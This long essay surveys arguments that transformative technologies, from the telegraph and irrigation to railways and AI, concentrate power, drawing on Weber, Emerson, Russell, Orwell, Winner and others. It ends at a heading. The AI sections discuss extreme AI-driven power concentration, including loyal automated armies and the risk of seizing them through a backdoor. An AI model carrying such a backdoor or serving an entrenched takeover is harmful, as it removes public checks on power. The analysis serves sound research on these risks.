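# Does transformative technology concentrate power, and is a gain in power a benefit?

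## What power, concentration and transformative technology mean

People who argue that technology concentrates power claim that the inventions that remake a society also leave fewer people in control of it. They have made this argument about the telegraph, and now make it most often about artificial intelligence (AI). It belongs to a tradition of political criticism that *The Technological Construction of Social Power* (Brey, 2007) traces from Karl Marx and his followers to largely independent critics such as Lewis Mumford and Michel Foucault.

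Much of the disagreement depends on how the terms are defined. A transformative technology is one that changes how a whole society produces, fights, governs or communicates. Printing, electricity and the internet are examples. The definition leaves out who gains and who loses, because if a technology counted as transformative only when it shifted power, the claim that transformative technology shifts power would be true by definition and could not be tested against evidence.

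### Power to act and power over others

The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out his will "despite resistance", whatever gives him that ability. He distinguished power from authority, which exists only where people obey a command because it is a command. A big bank that can force smaller ones into a cartel has power over them, but it has authority only if they obey its orders because they are orders.

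Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs (2026), in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, loosen Weber's definition slightly. They define power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. A farmer who can irrigate a dry field has power under this definition even though nobody resists him, but not under Weber's, because irrigating a field is not a social relationship.

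The looser definition therefore covers two abilities. Power to act is the ability to bring something about, whether or not it affects anyone else. Power over others is the ability to decide what other people do, what they get and what happens to them. Political scientists have mostly used "power" to mean the ability to control others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* quotes Robert Dahl's definition, under which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Brey treats power over others as a special case of power to act, since deciding what happens to someone is one way of bringing something about.

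A single technology can increase some people's power to act and also give others more power over them. Brey's example is a village that replaces its well with running water. Every household gains power to act because water now comes at the turn of a tap. The waterworks company gains power over the households because they need water and, once the well is gone, cannot get it elsewhere.

Brey adds that this dependence becomes a power relation only if the company has the will and the means to exploit it. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) defined power as a potential that exists between two parties even while neither makes a demand of the other, so the company would not need the will to exploit the dependence. Emerson's definition seems better for a question about technology, since a company's intentions can change with its owners long after the pipes are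 laid.

Brey describes five ways technology empowers people unequally. First, some people cannot afford it. When Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, many of the poor had no car in which to leave. Second, some people use it directly to control others, as employers do with electronic surveillance. Third, it may suit some users better than others. The mechanical tomato harvester made large Californian farms much more efficient and small ones only a little, so the small farms fell behind even where they improved. Fourth, a machine can lower the value of a skill, which weakens skilled workers when they bargain with management. Fifth, technology can create a one-sided dependence, as with the well in the village. These inequalities do not always concentrate power in a few hands. Unequal access to cars, for example, separates millions of drivers from millions of people without a car.

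### What concentration is, and what people confuse it with

In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) describes AI systems, like most technologies, as "force multipliers" that let fewer people have bigger effects on more choices in more lives. He measures the power of one party, A, over others along three dimensions. Degree is how much A can do to another party, B. It rises, for instance, when a lender can disable a leased car as soon as a payment is late. Scope is how much of B's life A can affect. Concentration, for Lazar, is how many people A has power over.

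An argument that power is moving into fewer hands needs a different sense of concentration, in which a small number of people or organisations hold a growing share of power. If ten broadcasters of equal size all double their audiences, each reaches twice as many people, so power is more concentrated in Lazar's sense, but each still holds a tenth of the total. A large amount of power is therefore not the same as concentrated power in this second sense, since the ten together can do far more than before and none has gained on the others.

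Concentration is also not the same as unequal wealth. Wealth is often a source of power, but Emerson points out that an asset that gives power in one relation may give none in another. For example, a planning officer on a modest salary can delay a billionaire's tower.

The most damaging confusion is between concentrated power and unaccountable power, because the two so often occur together. Lazar discusses the contact-tracing apps of the COVID-19 pandemic, which could work properly on most smartphones only through a protocol that Google and Apple had designed. The two companies chose a decentralised version, which protected privacy but could not support the manual tracing that health authorities were doing. Lazar sets aside whether they struck the right balance and objects that the decision belonged to the public health authorities of democracies. If a single national agency had made the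 decision, power would still have been concentrated, but voters could have held the agency accountable. Power can also be unaccountable without being concentrated, as when thousands of minor officials make decisions that nobody reviews.

### Measuring concentration

Economists commonly measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares of everyone in a market. For four holders with 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, it is

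0.40² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30.

Squaring gives extra weight to large holders. The largest of the four holds 40 per cent of the total but contributes more than half of the index.

The index is easier to picture as a number of equal holders, which is one divided by the index. If n holders have equal shares, each has 1/n, and the squares of those shares add up to 1/n. An index of 0.30 is therefore equivalent to 1/0.30, or about 3.3, equal holders. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), expresses shares as whole percentages, so its scale runs up to 10,000 and the four holders score 3,000. It generally counts a market above 1,800, the equivalent of between five and six equal firms, as highly concentrated. The Minneapolis Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, gives the example of a merger between two of ten equal widget makers.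 The merger raises the index from 1,000 to 1,200, which makes the nine remaining firms equivalent to about 8.3 equal ones.

The index is harder to apply to power than to sales, because power has no unit like the dollar. Emerson argued that power is a property of a relation, not of a person, so "X has power" is an empty statement until one adds over whom. He doubted that power means anything apart from particular relations. In practice, one can compute the index only for a stand-in, such as votes, sales, computing capacity or audience. The result depends on which stand-in one chooses and where one draws its boundary, a difficulty that Open Textbooks for Hong Kong notes even for ordinary markets.

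Exact shares can mislead too. Suppose the same four holders vote in an assembly where a motion needs 60 per cent. One way to gauge their power is to list every winning coalition and count how often each holder's defection would make the coalition lose. The holder of 40 per cent is decisive five times, the holders of 30 and 20 per cent three times each, and the holder of 10 per cent once. So the holder of 30 per cent has 50 per cent more votes than the holder of 20 per cent but the same ability to decide the outcome. Under a unanimity rule, all four would have equal power, and even the smallest holder could block any motion.

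### The small supplier who can stop everyone

Emerson's theory explains why size can be a poor guide to power. In it, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. Whatever A's size, that dependence rises with how much B wants what A provides and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere.

In October 2025 a dispute between the Netherlands and China interrupted supplies from the chipmaker Nexperia. According to Caixin Global (2025), the company had 5 per cent of the market for the simple "discrete" chips used in cars, yet Honda cut output at its Ontario plant by half. A 5 per cent share adds only 0.0025 to a Herfindahl index. *Chip shortage puts German carmakers in a tight spot* (Wetzel, 2025) puts Nexperia's share at 40 per cent of the global market, which suggests that the estimate depends heavily on how the market is defined. The index can also be calculated for the wrong market. Gizmodo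 reports that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced AI chips, but a table of chip sales would not include it.

The most systematic evidence comes from Hungarian value-added-tax records, which Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2021) used in *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* to reconstruct who supplied whom among 91,595 companies. They then simulated the failure of each company in turn. Its customers ran short of inputs and cut production, its suppliers lost orders, and the losses spread from there. A shortage of an input essential to the customer's industry capped the customer's output, while a shortage of any other input only reduced it. The failure of any one of 32 companies would have affected about 23 per cent of the network's output. These companies differed in size by a factor of up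 to about ten thousand. Roughly two thirds of them depended on one another so tightly that the failure of one brought down the rest, and the others, some of them small, supplied that core. *Inferring supply networks from mobile phone data* (2021) reports much the same pattern, with 65 firms in the top group and an equally wide range of sizes.

The 23 per cent figure deserves some caution because it assumes that nobody replaces the failed company. When Diem and colleagues treated every input as inessential, the group of extremely risky firms disappeared. *Reconstructing Large Scale Production Networks* (2025) adds that networks which leave out firms or minor suppliers make an economy look more fragile than it is. The Hungarian network left out one-off transactions.

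A company can also be critical without being powerful. Even if its bankruptcy would hurt everyone, it cannot necessarily make anyone do anything. To turn its position into power, it must be able to withhold supply on purpose and survive doing so. In Emerson's relation, dependence is also mutual, and a small supplier may need its one large customer as badly as the customer needs it. Power depends on the difference between the two dependences. Shares don't measure this difference, so a claim that some technology has concentrated power needs evidence about both shares and dependence.

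### Extreme concentration through AI

Most concentration of power is partial and temporary. Stead and Hobbs define the worst case for AI by three conditions. First, AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, whether economic, political, military or over what people believe. Second, that actor or group uses the power to severely disempower a majority of people. Third, the disempowerment becomes entrenched in an order that sustains itself and that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse.

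Each part of the definition excludes some cases. The acquisition requirement excludes an economic collapse that leaves most people helpless without putting anyone in charge. The disempowerment requirement excludes a lead that takes no power from others. Stead and Hobbs cite Nvidia's 83 per cent share of AI chip sales by value in early 2026, which is evidence that a company has acquired something, but voters, workers and rival firms could still have all the leverage they had before. The entrenchment requirement excludes a dictator who is removed by the next coup.

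The case for treating entrenchment separately rests on how concentrations of power have ended in the past. Rulers have depended on a ruling coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials to stay in office. Ordinary people have been able to withhold their labour, spending and military service. Rival states and companies have caught up, and leaders have died. Stead and Hobbs argue that AI could weaken each of these checks, for example by letting a ruler carry out orders through loyal machines.

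The definition is demanding but imprecise. "Sufficient", "severely" and "meaningfully" have no thresholds, so two people could agree on every fact about a country and still disagree about whether it qualifies. Entrenchment is also hard to detect in time, because the surest sign that nobody can reverse an arrangement is that people have tried to reverse it and failed. Stead and Hobbs hold that power does harm only when someone exercises it. Philosophers who object to domination, meaning subjection to another's unchecked power whether or not that person uses it, would dispute this.

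### Three groups and two questions

Politicians, scientists and journalists hold different kinds of power. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) distinguishes five kinds and the institutions that carry them. Politicians hold authoritative power, through legislatures and legal systems, and physical power, through armies and police. Scientists hold epistemic power, or technical knowledge, through research institutions and databases. Journalists hold narrative power, because they command public attention through the media and shape how people interpret what they take to be fact. None of the three groups holds the fifth kind, economic power. The people who hold it fund laboratories and newspapers, so a scientist may understand a technology thoroughly while an employer decides what happens to it.

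A group can also gain power without that power becoming more concentrated. If a new medium makes journalism more influential and multiplies the number of journalists, the profession gains power, but each journalist's share of it may be smaller.

The factual question is whether transformative technologies raise the share of power that a few people hold, and in which of these groups. The evaluative question is whether a gain in power benefits the person who gains it, whether it benefits everyone else, and whether concentrated power does harm or good. Brey makes much the same distinction, and Weber insisted that sociological analysis must set value judgments aside.

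Answering the factual question does not settle the evaluative one, because power over people need not work against them. Brey gives the example of parents and teachers, who may use their power for a child's good and gain nothing themselves. If the old well was making their children ill, the villagers may have been right to lay their pipes, even knowing what the waterworks could do to them. Likewise, someone can be certain that concentrated power corrupts whoever holds it without knowing whether the printing press concentrated power.

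## The argument that new technology concentrates power

Three writers in Britain made the argument in a general form. The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1924), in *Icarus or The Future of Science*, feared that science would serve dominant groups, and he worked the point out more fully in *The Impact of Science on Society* (1953). The literary scholar C. S. Lewis (1944), in *The Abolition of Man*, argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is really power that some people have over others. George Orwell, in *You and the Atom Bomb*, an essay of October 1945, asked how difficult the new weapon was to make. None of them set the argument out in steps, but together their reasoning comes to four premises:

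1. A new technique gives people a capacity they did not have before.
2. Using that capacity takes costly equipment or direction from a centre.
3. Whoever controls the equipment or gives the directions can withhold the capacity from other people or aim it at them.
4. The older checks on those in control become weaker.

If all four are true, fewer people hold power and each of them holds more, which is how Russell summed up the effect of the telegraph. The holders are few because the technology is expensive and centrally directed. A technology that anyone could use at home might give millions of people power over one another without changing anyone's share of power. The checks matter because a president who acquires an air force gains little power if the legislature can still ground it.

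### A new capacity

Russell thought science had so far mostly made people's passions easier to satisfy without changing them. His clearest example is the telegraph. Before it, news travelled no faster than a horse, so a highwayman could outride the report of his crime. Constantine proclaimed himself emperor at York and had almost reached Rome before the authorities there knew he was coming. With the telegraph, the police could alert a port before a fugitive reached it.

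Few technologies create a capacity from nothing, though. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI did not originate authoritarian practices but can extend their reach, cut their cost and make it harder to hold anyone accountable. A secret police force could always follow one dissident, for example, but following everybody was too expensive. This objection only requires rewording the argument, because a large enough fall in cost has the same effect as a new capacity.

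A case from nineteenth-century Chicago fits the argument less well. The political theorist Langdon Winner (1986), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, describes how Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines for his reaper factory while he was fighting the moulders' union. Unskilled labourers ran the machines, which produced worse castings at a higher cost than the old process. The company abandoned them after three years, but by then the union was gone. The machines had shifted power while making production worse. One can reply that they gave McCormick a new capacity, the ability to make castings without the union's members. But if "capacity" is defined that broadly, the first premise is true of almost any technology and is of very little use in predicting who will end up with power.

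### Costly equipment

Russell argued in 1924 that expensive fixed capital requires large organisations. He later gave the examples of oil companies, which have to be large to afford long pipelines, and large air forces, which only great powers can afford.

Orwell argued that an age tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He counted tanks, battleships and bombers as the first kind of weapon, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades as the second. He thought the American and French revolutions were possible because workshops almost anywhere could make muskets. The breech-loading rifle was more complex, but scores of countries could make it and it was easy to smuggle, so even Boers and Moroccans could fight for their independence. After that, he thought, every military development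 favoured the state. The number of states that could wage war on a grand scale fell from five in 1939 to three in 1945, and the atomic bomb seemed to require an industrial effort that only three or four countries could manage.

The cheap weapons Orwell describes are counterexamples to the second premise. A musket gives its owner a capacity he can use against others, but nothing about it keeps the number of owners small. Gunpowder also shows that "a technology" can be too broad a category for the argument. Russell credits gunpowder with the strength of the Tudor kings, because the barons' castles could not withstand artillery, while Orwell credits the musket with popular revolution. Both may be right, because gunpowder was used both in artillery, which took a treasury to pay for, and in muskets, which farmers could afford.

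Orwell's rule rests on examples he picked himself, and he expected others to find exceptions. The rule also says that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it", so whether rifles help them depends less on the price of a rifle than on the price of whatever defeats riflemen.

Outside war, the best figures on cost come from Brey's example of the Californian tomato harvester. According to Winner, each harvester cost more than $50,000. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose. By the late 1970s the machines had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner blames a long-standing pattern in which research at publicly supported agricultural colleges favoured large producers, though he does not think anyone planned the outcome. If he is right, the harvester was expensive partly because of whom its engineers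 worked for, and research aimed at small farms might have led to a different machine.

### Direction from a centre

A separate argument is that new technology concentrates power by letting leaders direct people far away. The telegraph matters more to this argument than any expensive machine. In Elizabeth I's time, English merchants who wanted to trade with Russia could only choose an energetic emissary, give him letters, goods and money, and hope he succeeded. He was free to use his own judgment, as were ambassadors and provincial governors. Russell argued that the telegraph took this freedom away, in companies as well as governments.

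In *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, the economists Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014) tested something close to this on manufacturing firms in the United States and Europe. They started from the theory of management by exception, in which employees solve ordinary problems themselves and pass unusual ones up. It predicts that employees will refer more decisions to their bosses when communication is cheaper, and make more themselves when they have easier access to information. The data fitted the theory. Data networks, the telegraph's descendants, were associated with less autonomy for workers and plant managers. Software that gives plant managers better information about the business was associated with more autonomy for them, as was computer-aided design and manufacturing for production workers. The results were similar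 when Bloom and colleagues used differences in telecommunication costs caused by national regulation, which makes it less likely that centralised firms had simply bought more networks. So Russell seems to have been right about the telegraph but wrong to generalise from it, at least within firms.

AI handles both communication and information, so its effect is harder to predict. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect it to centralise power. They begin with the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planning fails because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot, who often cannot put it into words. AI may turn much of that knowledge into data that a headquarters can hold, and it lets the headquarters process far more data.

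In the simplest version of their model, a headquarters deals with two local managers, say of two cafés. Let λ be the factor by which directing the cafés jointly multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort. Let α, between 0 and 1, be the share of that value (before any multiplication) that she could secure alone if she owned her café and fell out with headquarters. Ownership by headquarters is then more efficient whenever

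λ > 1 + 3α.

The 3 comes from how the parties divide the proceeds. What a manager could earn alone has a weight of 1/2, three times the 1/6 weight on what she could earn in partnership with headquarters. If she could secure half the value alone, joint direction would have to multiply it by more than 2.5. The model represents Hayek's case as local knowledge that cannot be transferred. Owning the cafés then gives headquarters no extra incentive to invest but gives managers more, so local ownership is better.

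The second version has N managers and a headquarters that can keep track of only K of them. The condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and α at one half, a headquarters that can follow two cafés needs λ to be above about 8.1, while one that can follow all ten needs it to be above only about 1.6. AI favours the centre in this model because it raises K, the number of cafés headquarters can follow.

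Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to Mrs. Fields Cookies, which ran its shops this way in the 1980s. Headquarters used a system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. However, their model assumes a centre from the start, because managers in it cannot form a partnership without headquarters.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge can also move from the centre to local businesses. A franchise's headquarters knows about marketing and supply chains, while much of what the local manager does is already in the franchise manual. With AI, a café owner might get headquarters' expertise without joining the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen, but think the centre will still have the advantage where local decisions depend heavily on one another. Goldfarb's outcome also requires AI to spread widely, with several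 competing models and rules that permit open ones. No model of a single firm can therefore settle the dispute, because it is partly about who will be able to get the technology.

### What a technology requires and what merely suits it

Critics often call arguments of this kind technologically deterministic. Winner describes naive technological determinism as the idea that technology develops purely by its own internal dynamic and then moulds society to fit. He rejects that idea, but he also rejects the opposite view, that only the surrounding social and economic system matters, because it implies that technical things do not matter at all.

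He instead asks how tightly a technology is tied to a political arrangement. Some technologies require a particular arrangement, in the practical sense that they would not work without it. Others are strongly compatible with one arrangement but could work under another. He also asks whether the arrangement is internal to the technical system or extends to the society around it.

The atomic bomb is Winner's clearest example of a technology that requires a particular form of authority. Because it is so lethal, it needs a rigid chain of command under any regime. But this requirement applies only to operating the weapon, and a democracy can try to keep that kind of authority out of its politics. Friedrich Engels made a similar claim about cotton mills, railways and ships in 1872, when he told anarchists that the machinery of a big factory was more despotic than the capitalists who owned it. The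 historian Alfred Chandler documented how American railways needed a hierarchy of salaried managers because small family firms mostly could not run them. Winner accepts that large systems are often highly compatible with hierarchy but leaves open whether they require it. Some people took car assembly teams in Sweden and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia as evidence that large systems do not require hierarchy.

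The distinction seriously weakens the argument in its general form. To concentrate power in a society, a technology must do more than put someone in charge of each installation. A country with a hundred independent railways has a hundred hierarchies, and none of them has to govern the others.

A technology's internal requirements can spread to the rest of society, though. Winner discusses proposals to fuel reactors with recycled plutonium, which terrorists might steal. The legal scholar Russell Ayres predicted that governments would come under pressure to remove the checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive, and that after a theft the case for turning the country upside down to find the plutonium would be overwhelming. Once the plutonium exists, people who object to security measures such as wiretaps look unrealistic, even though no law of physics requires those measures.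 Winner argues that societies have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology and lose much of it as money, equipment and habits build up around that choice. Although determinism explains poorly why societies adopt technologies, it explains somewhat better what happens afterwards.

Russell comes close to determinism when he calls the growing power of officials an inevitable result of scientific technique. But he also says steam transport did less harm than the early cotton mills, mainly because slavery had ended and democracy had grown.

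### Withholding a capacity or aiming it at others

Lewis argued from the examples of the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive. Paying to fly does not give a passenger a power of his own, just as paying a porter to carry him would not make him strong. The people who make or sell these things, permit their sale or own the sources of production can refuse him. Aeroplanes can also bomb him, and the wireless can expose him to propaganda. People now alive use contraceptives to decide whether later generations will exist. Lewis thought that power over nature must always give some people power over others, and he insisted that he was not complaining about misuse.

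Public ownership would not change much, in his view. Without a world state, one nation would still have power over others, and within each nation the government would have power over the people. Russell similarly concluded that under socialism, officials would inherit the capitalists' power unless someone found a way to control them. Spreading ownership also does not necessarily spread control. Russell noticed that even under capitalism, owners are often not in control. Railway shareholders had no adequate means of organising against their directors, and an American railway president was "almost a monarch".

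People who control a capacity can nearly always withhold it, since otherwise we would hardly say that they controlled it. How much power this gives them over others depends on what Emerson called dependence, which is greater when those others have fewer alternatives. Russell once lived in an American farmhouse that relied entirely on electricity. When blizzards brought down the wires, he found life there almost intolerable, and he thought that a rebel whose supply the authorities cut off would soon have to give in. A rebel who also had a wood stove would depend less on that supply and could hold out longer.

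Lewis's third example, birth control, is difficult for the argument. Russell had used it in 1924 to illustrate the opposite tendency. He wrote that the French as a nation wanted a large population to win wars, but as individuals wanted small families so that each child would inherit more. The individual desire won, and birth control was spreading even though most governments opposed it. Lewis is right that a couple's decision affects people who are not yet born, but millions of couples decide separately, so this power over others is not concentrated unless planners take over the choice, as Lewis feared they would.

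### Whether the older checks weaken

Distance and the possibility of revolt used to protect people from their rulers. Russell thought the telegraph had removed much of the protection that distance gave, and the aeroplane much of the protection that revolt gave, since no rebellion could now succeed without the support of at least part of the air force. Orwell feared that the atomic bomb would remove what remained of both protections.

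But political checks were growing stronger over much of the same period, as Russell's remark about democracy and steam transport implies. He argued that formal democracy could advance while real democratic control shrank, because leaders gained better means of persuasion, such as newspapers. He wanted to treat such questions quantitatively and proposed measuring organisation by the proportion of a person's acts that some group's orders or advice determine, but he had no figures for it.

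Technology can also create checks on power. Russell observed that when one man refuses to work, he loses his wages and nobody else need care, but a strike in a vital industry hurts the whole community. The more interdependent an economy is, the more such industries it has.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2013) argues in *Power And The Internet* that newcomers benefit first from a new technology because they are nimble. For example, the FBI was incompetent at investigating internet crime in the early 1990s, and users later easily evaded China's censors. Large institutions adopt the technology late, but they have more power for it to magnify.

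The last step of Schneier's argument needs more support than he gives it. Suppose that institutions have 80 units of power and everyone else has 20. Everyone else doubles their power first, so the institutions' share falls from 80 to 67 per cent. Then the institutions double theirs, and the totals are 160 and 40. The gap is twice as wide as at the start, but the institutions' share is back at 80 per cent. To end with a larger share than they started with, the institutions must magnify their power by a larger factor than everyone else does, not just have more power to magnify. If they tripled it, they would end with 86 per cent.

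Schneier gives two reasons to expect a larger factor for powerful institutions. One is that they use the technology more effectively, which is possible but hardly certain, since he also calls them ponderous. The other, which seems stronger, is that they can change the technology itself. Telecom carriers have lobbied for the right to treat some internet traffic differently, and governments have imposed their own rules on the parts of the network within their borders.

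In *The Quick vs. the Strong*, a 2017 essay on his blog, Schneier judged that trends then favoured the strong but expected newer technologies to tip the balance back. His evidence comes mainly from the first decades of the internet, which show one shift in power but not yet a repeating cycle. Schneier and Nathan Sanders also leave the outcome open for AI in *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), which discusses how people could use it to distribute power. According to *AI Is a Power Amplifier*, they think AI's effect on democracy depends less on the technology than on how people choose to apply it.

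Those who are ahead may be able to stop the balance of power from shifting back. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the leaders in AI could file broad patents on an unprecedented scale, or use temporary influence to shape regulation in their favour. Whether a technology weakens checks on power therefore has to be established case by case. It does not follow from the technology being powerful, or even from few people controlling it today.

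### The features that decide the matter

The premises about cost, central direction and checks hold for some technologies but not others. Much of the difference comes from how much a technology costs, whether people can divide it into small units, how easily they can copy it, and how much skilled labour it needs.

A technology's cost matters relative to what rivals and opponents can pay, as Orwell's condition about answers to a weapon implies. Divisibility is easy to misjudge, because people can often divide the use of a thing without dividing control of it. An airline sells single seats, but passengers have no say in where the aircraft goes or who may board. Solar panels can divide both use and control. Winner reported their advocates' argument that it makes more sense to build them in many scattered installations, which local people can understand and run, but he doubted that this made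 them inherently democratic. If one owner supplied a whole town from a solar farm, that owner would have much the same hold over the town as the owner of any other power station.

Copying spreads a capacity quickly, but the advantage may then go to whoever holds some other scarce resource. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that if everyone has AI that can fully analyse public information, the advantage goes to whoever has the most capital to act on it. An investor with a billion dollars can profit more from the same forecast than one with a thousand. This prediction is theoretical, and Goldfarb instead expects cheap AI to let one person do the work of whole departments, citing an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on an innovation task. Both could be right in different trades, since running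 a fleet of lorries takes far more capital than writing software.

Skilled labour differs from the other three features because it gives the people who operate a technology bargaining power over its owners. McCormick bought his machines to remove that power, and strikers in a vital industry rely on it. Russell thought that a rebellion could still succeed if part of the air force joined it, but this is true only while aircraft need crews. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists loyal automated armies and bureaucracies among the ways AI could concentrate power, and warns that insiders or foreign enemies might seize control of such an army through a backdoor.

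## How technology changes what political rulers need from others

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out decisions, taxpayers to supply money and informers to report on opponents. Members of a ruling coalition can withdraw their cooperation, so the ruler has to give them something in return. A new technology can change how many of these people the ruler needs.

Suppose a government collects 100 a year and each supporter costs 1 to keep loyal. A ruler who needs a coalition of 60 pays out 60 and keeps 40. If a technology cuts the coalition needed to 10, the ruler pays out 10 and keeps 90. The other 50 have lost their leverage over the government, although nobody has changed the constitution or taken away anyone's vote.

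The price may not stay at 1, because each of the ten may now be harder to do without. The ruler still gains if each is paid less than 6, since at 6 the ruler keeps 100 − (10 × 6) = 40, the same as before. In Emerson's terms, the price depends on how easily the ruler could replace them. Ten engineers who alone understand the surveillance system can demand more than ten palace guards whom any strong recruit could replace.

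Revenue may not stay at 100 either. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even tax collection relies on widespread voluntary compliance rather than constant coercion. If the 50 people who lost their places hid enough income to cut revenue to 50, the ruler would again keep only 40. Shrinking the coalition therefore leaves the ruler with more only if the people left out cannot reduce revenue too much.

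This dependence may explain much of why states serve their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more inclusive because they needed their people's labour, taxes and military service. A state that competes with its neighbours needs educated workers and motivated soldiers, so it has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. If that is right, a technology that changes what the state needs should eventually change how it treats people.

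### Irrigation and the peasants a ruler could ignore

Irrigation is a good test of this because its effects have had centuries to appear. In *Oriental Despotism* (1957), the historian Karl August Wittfogel argued that large canal systems required strong central leadership and so produced despots. Anthropologists and archaeologists have refuted his claim that irrigation created the first states, since states existed centuries before large canals did. In *Irrigation and Autocracy*, Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender (2017) tested a narrower claim, that countries whose farming depended on irrigation are less democratic today. They found that these countries score about six points lower on a 21-point democracy scale than countries that relied on rain.

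Autocrats may be better at building canals, so a link between irrigation and autocracy would not show which came first. Bentzen and colleagues therefore used land and climate data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization to estimate the share of each country's farmland on which irrigation would more than double the harvest. This share is 1 for Egypt and 0 for the United Kingdom, and it does not depend on how many canals a government has built.

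In their working paper on 160 countries, Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender (2012) found a raw gap of 9.7 points between a country with full irrigation potential and one with none. Adjusting for continent, climate, oil, income and other factors reduced the gap to about seven points. It was about eleven points among countries that Europeans never colonised and about six among former colonies. Bentzen and colleagues think colonisation disturbed the older pattern by bringing in European institutions.

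Irrigation potential only weakly predicts actual irrigation. Among 312 premodern farming societies, the correlation between the two was 0.31, so potential accounts for about a tenth of the variation in who irrigated. Dry countries also differ from wet ones in ways that statistical adjustments can't fully capture, though the published study found similar results when it compared regions within countries.

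The proposed mechanism fits the example of the shrinking coalition well. Whoever guards the head of a canal can cut off water to every farmer below it, which nobody can do with rain. Irrigation also made harvests easier to predict. Egyptian officials could estimate the harvest from the height of the Nile flood and set taxes in advance, and a landlord who knew how much water a tenant had received knew roughly how much grain to expect. Neither needed many overseers or informers. A government that can calculate what people owe also has less reason to offer them representation in return for taxes.

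Sometimes landlords gained the power instead of the ruler. Bentzen and colleagues quote a geographer who described Persia in the 1920s, where a wealthy family could buy desert land, build a water system and reduce to near-slavery the tenants who came for the water. The published version of *Irrigation and Autocracy* attributes the effect to landed elites who monopolised water and farmland, and finds that dependence on irrigation predicts unequal landholding. A ruler in such a country could ignore the peasants but probably not the landlords.

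Canals did not make this outcome unavoidable, either. The political economist Elinor Ostrom showed that farmers can build and run irrigation systems themselves. Bentzen and colleagues accept this but argue that farmer-run systems tend to be short-lived, and that rulers or elites were likely to seize them when property rights were weak. In Winner's terms, large-scale irrigation was highly compatible with central control but did not strictly require it.

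Bentzen and colleagues think that landowners who gained power through irrigation were later able to resist democracy, even in economies where farming had become much less important. They do not think irrigation has much direct effect on politics now, so Sweden would not turn autocratic overnight if it acquired Egypt's climate. The distribution of power that a technology helps to create can therefore last long after the technology stops mattering to the economy.

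### Railways and the soldiers a ruler could not do without

Railways had the opposite effect on what rulers needed. Before railways, armies had to carry any supplies they brought, and they mostly fed themselves from the land they crossed. Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. Even if millions of men had been willing to fight, an army of that size would have exhausted the local food almost at once.

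Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and concluded that the railway made mass armies possible. In the 443 country-years of war covered by an earlier version (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012), armies were about two million men larger on average after 1859, when France first made significant use of railways in a campaign. The share of the population under arms rose by 2.1 percentage points, which is more than the average share in the eighteenth century, 1.6 per cent. After 1970, by which time guided missiles let states strike accurately from a distance, the share fell by about as much as it had risen.

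Onorato and colleagues found no general increase in army size or mobilisation after 1789, although many scholars trace mass armies to the French Revolution and its idea of the nation in arms. They did find signs that nationalism and railways reinforced each other, perhaps because patriotism made people willing to fight and trains made it possible to feed them.

A change after a particular date could have many causes, and the two world wars account for most of the increase. Onorato and colleagues therefore also looked at how much railway track each country had and whether it owned cruise missiles. Countries with more track mobilised more of their people, and countries with cruise missiles mobilised fewer. Once the analysis included these two variables, the dates no longer had a statistically significant effect. The evidence is weaker for missiles than for railways, because great powers have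 fought few wars since 1970 and states may buy missiles because they want smaller armies.

The need for soldiers changed whom states recruited. Conscription existed before railways, but the rich could usually escape it, often by paying for a replacement. Apart from Prussia and, briefly, revolutionary France, the European great powers made conscription universal only after railways had become important in war: Austria in 1868, Russia in 1874, and France in 1905. Governments then needed the middle classes as well as peasants and the urban poor. Several countries introduced universal suffrage during the First World War, and Onorato and colleagues cite research that associates mass warfare with more progressive taxes and smaller income shares for the rich. One would expect such concessions from a ruler who needs 60 supporters instead of 10.

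Mass conscription does not always lead to democracy. Russia adopted universal conscription and remained an autocracy for decades. A conscript who is alone in refusing to fight can expect severe punishment, so the government's need for soldiers gives them power only if enough of them can refuse together. When soldiers gain rights, those rights need not be democratic. Onorato and colleagues give the example of China in the 1940s, where the Communists put the people who fought for the party on a more equal footing by abolishing landlords' privileges, but did not give them competitive elections.

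### Phones that help people refuse together

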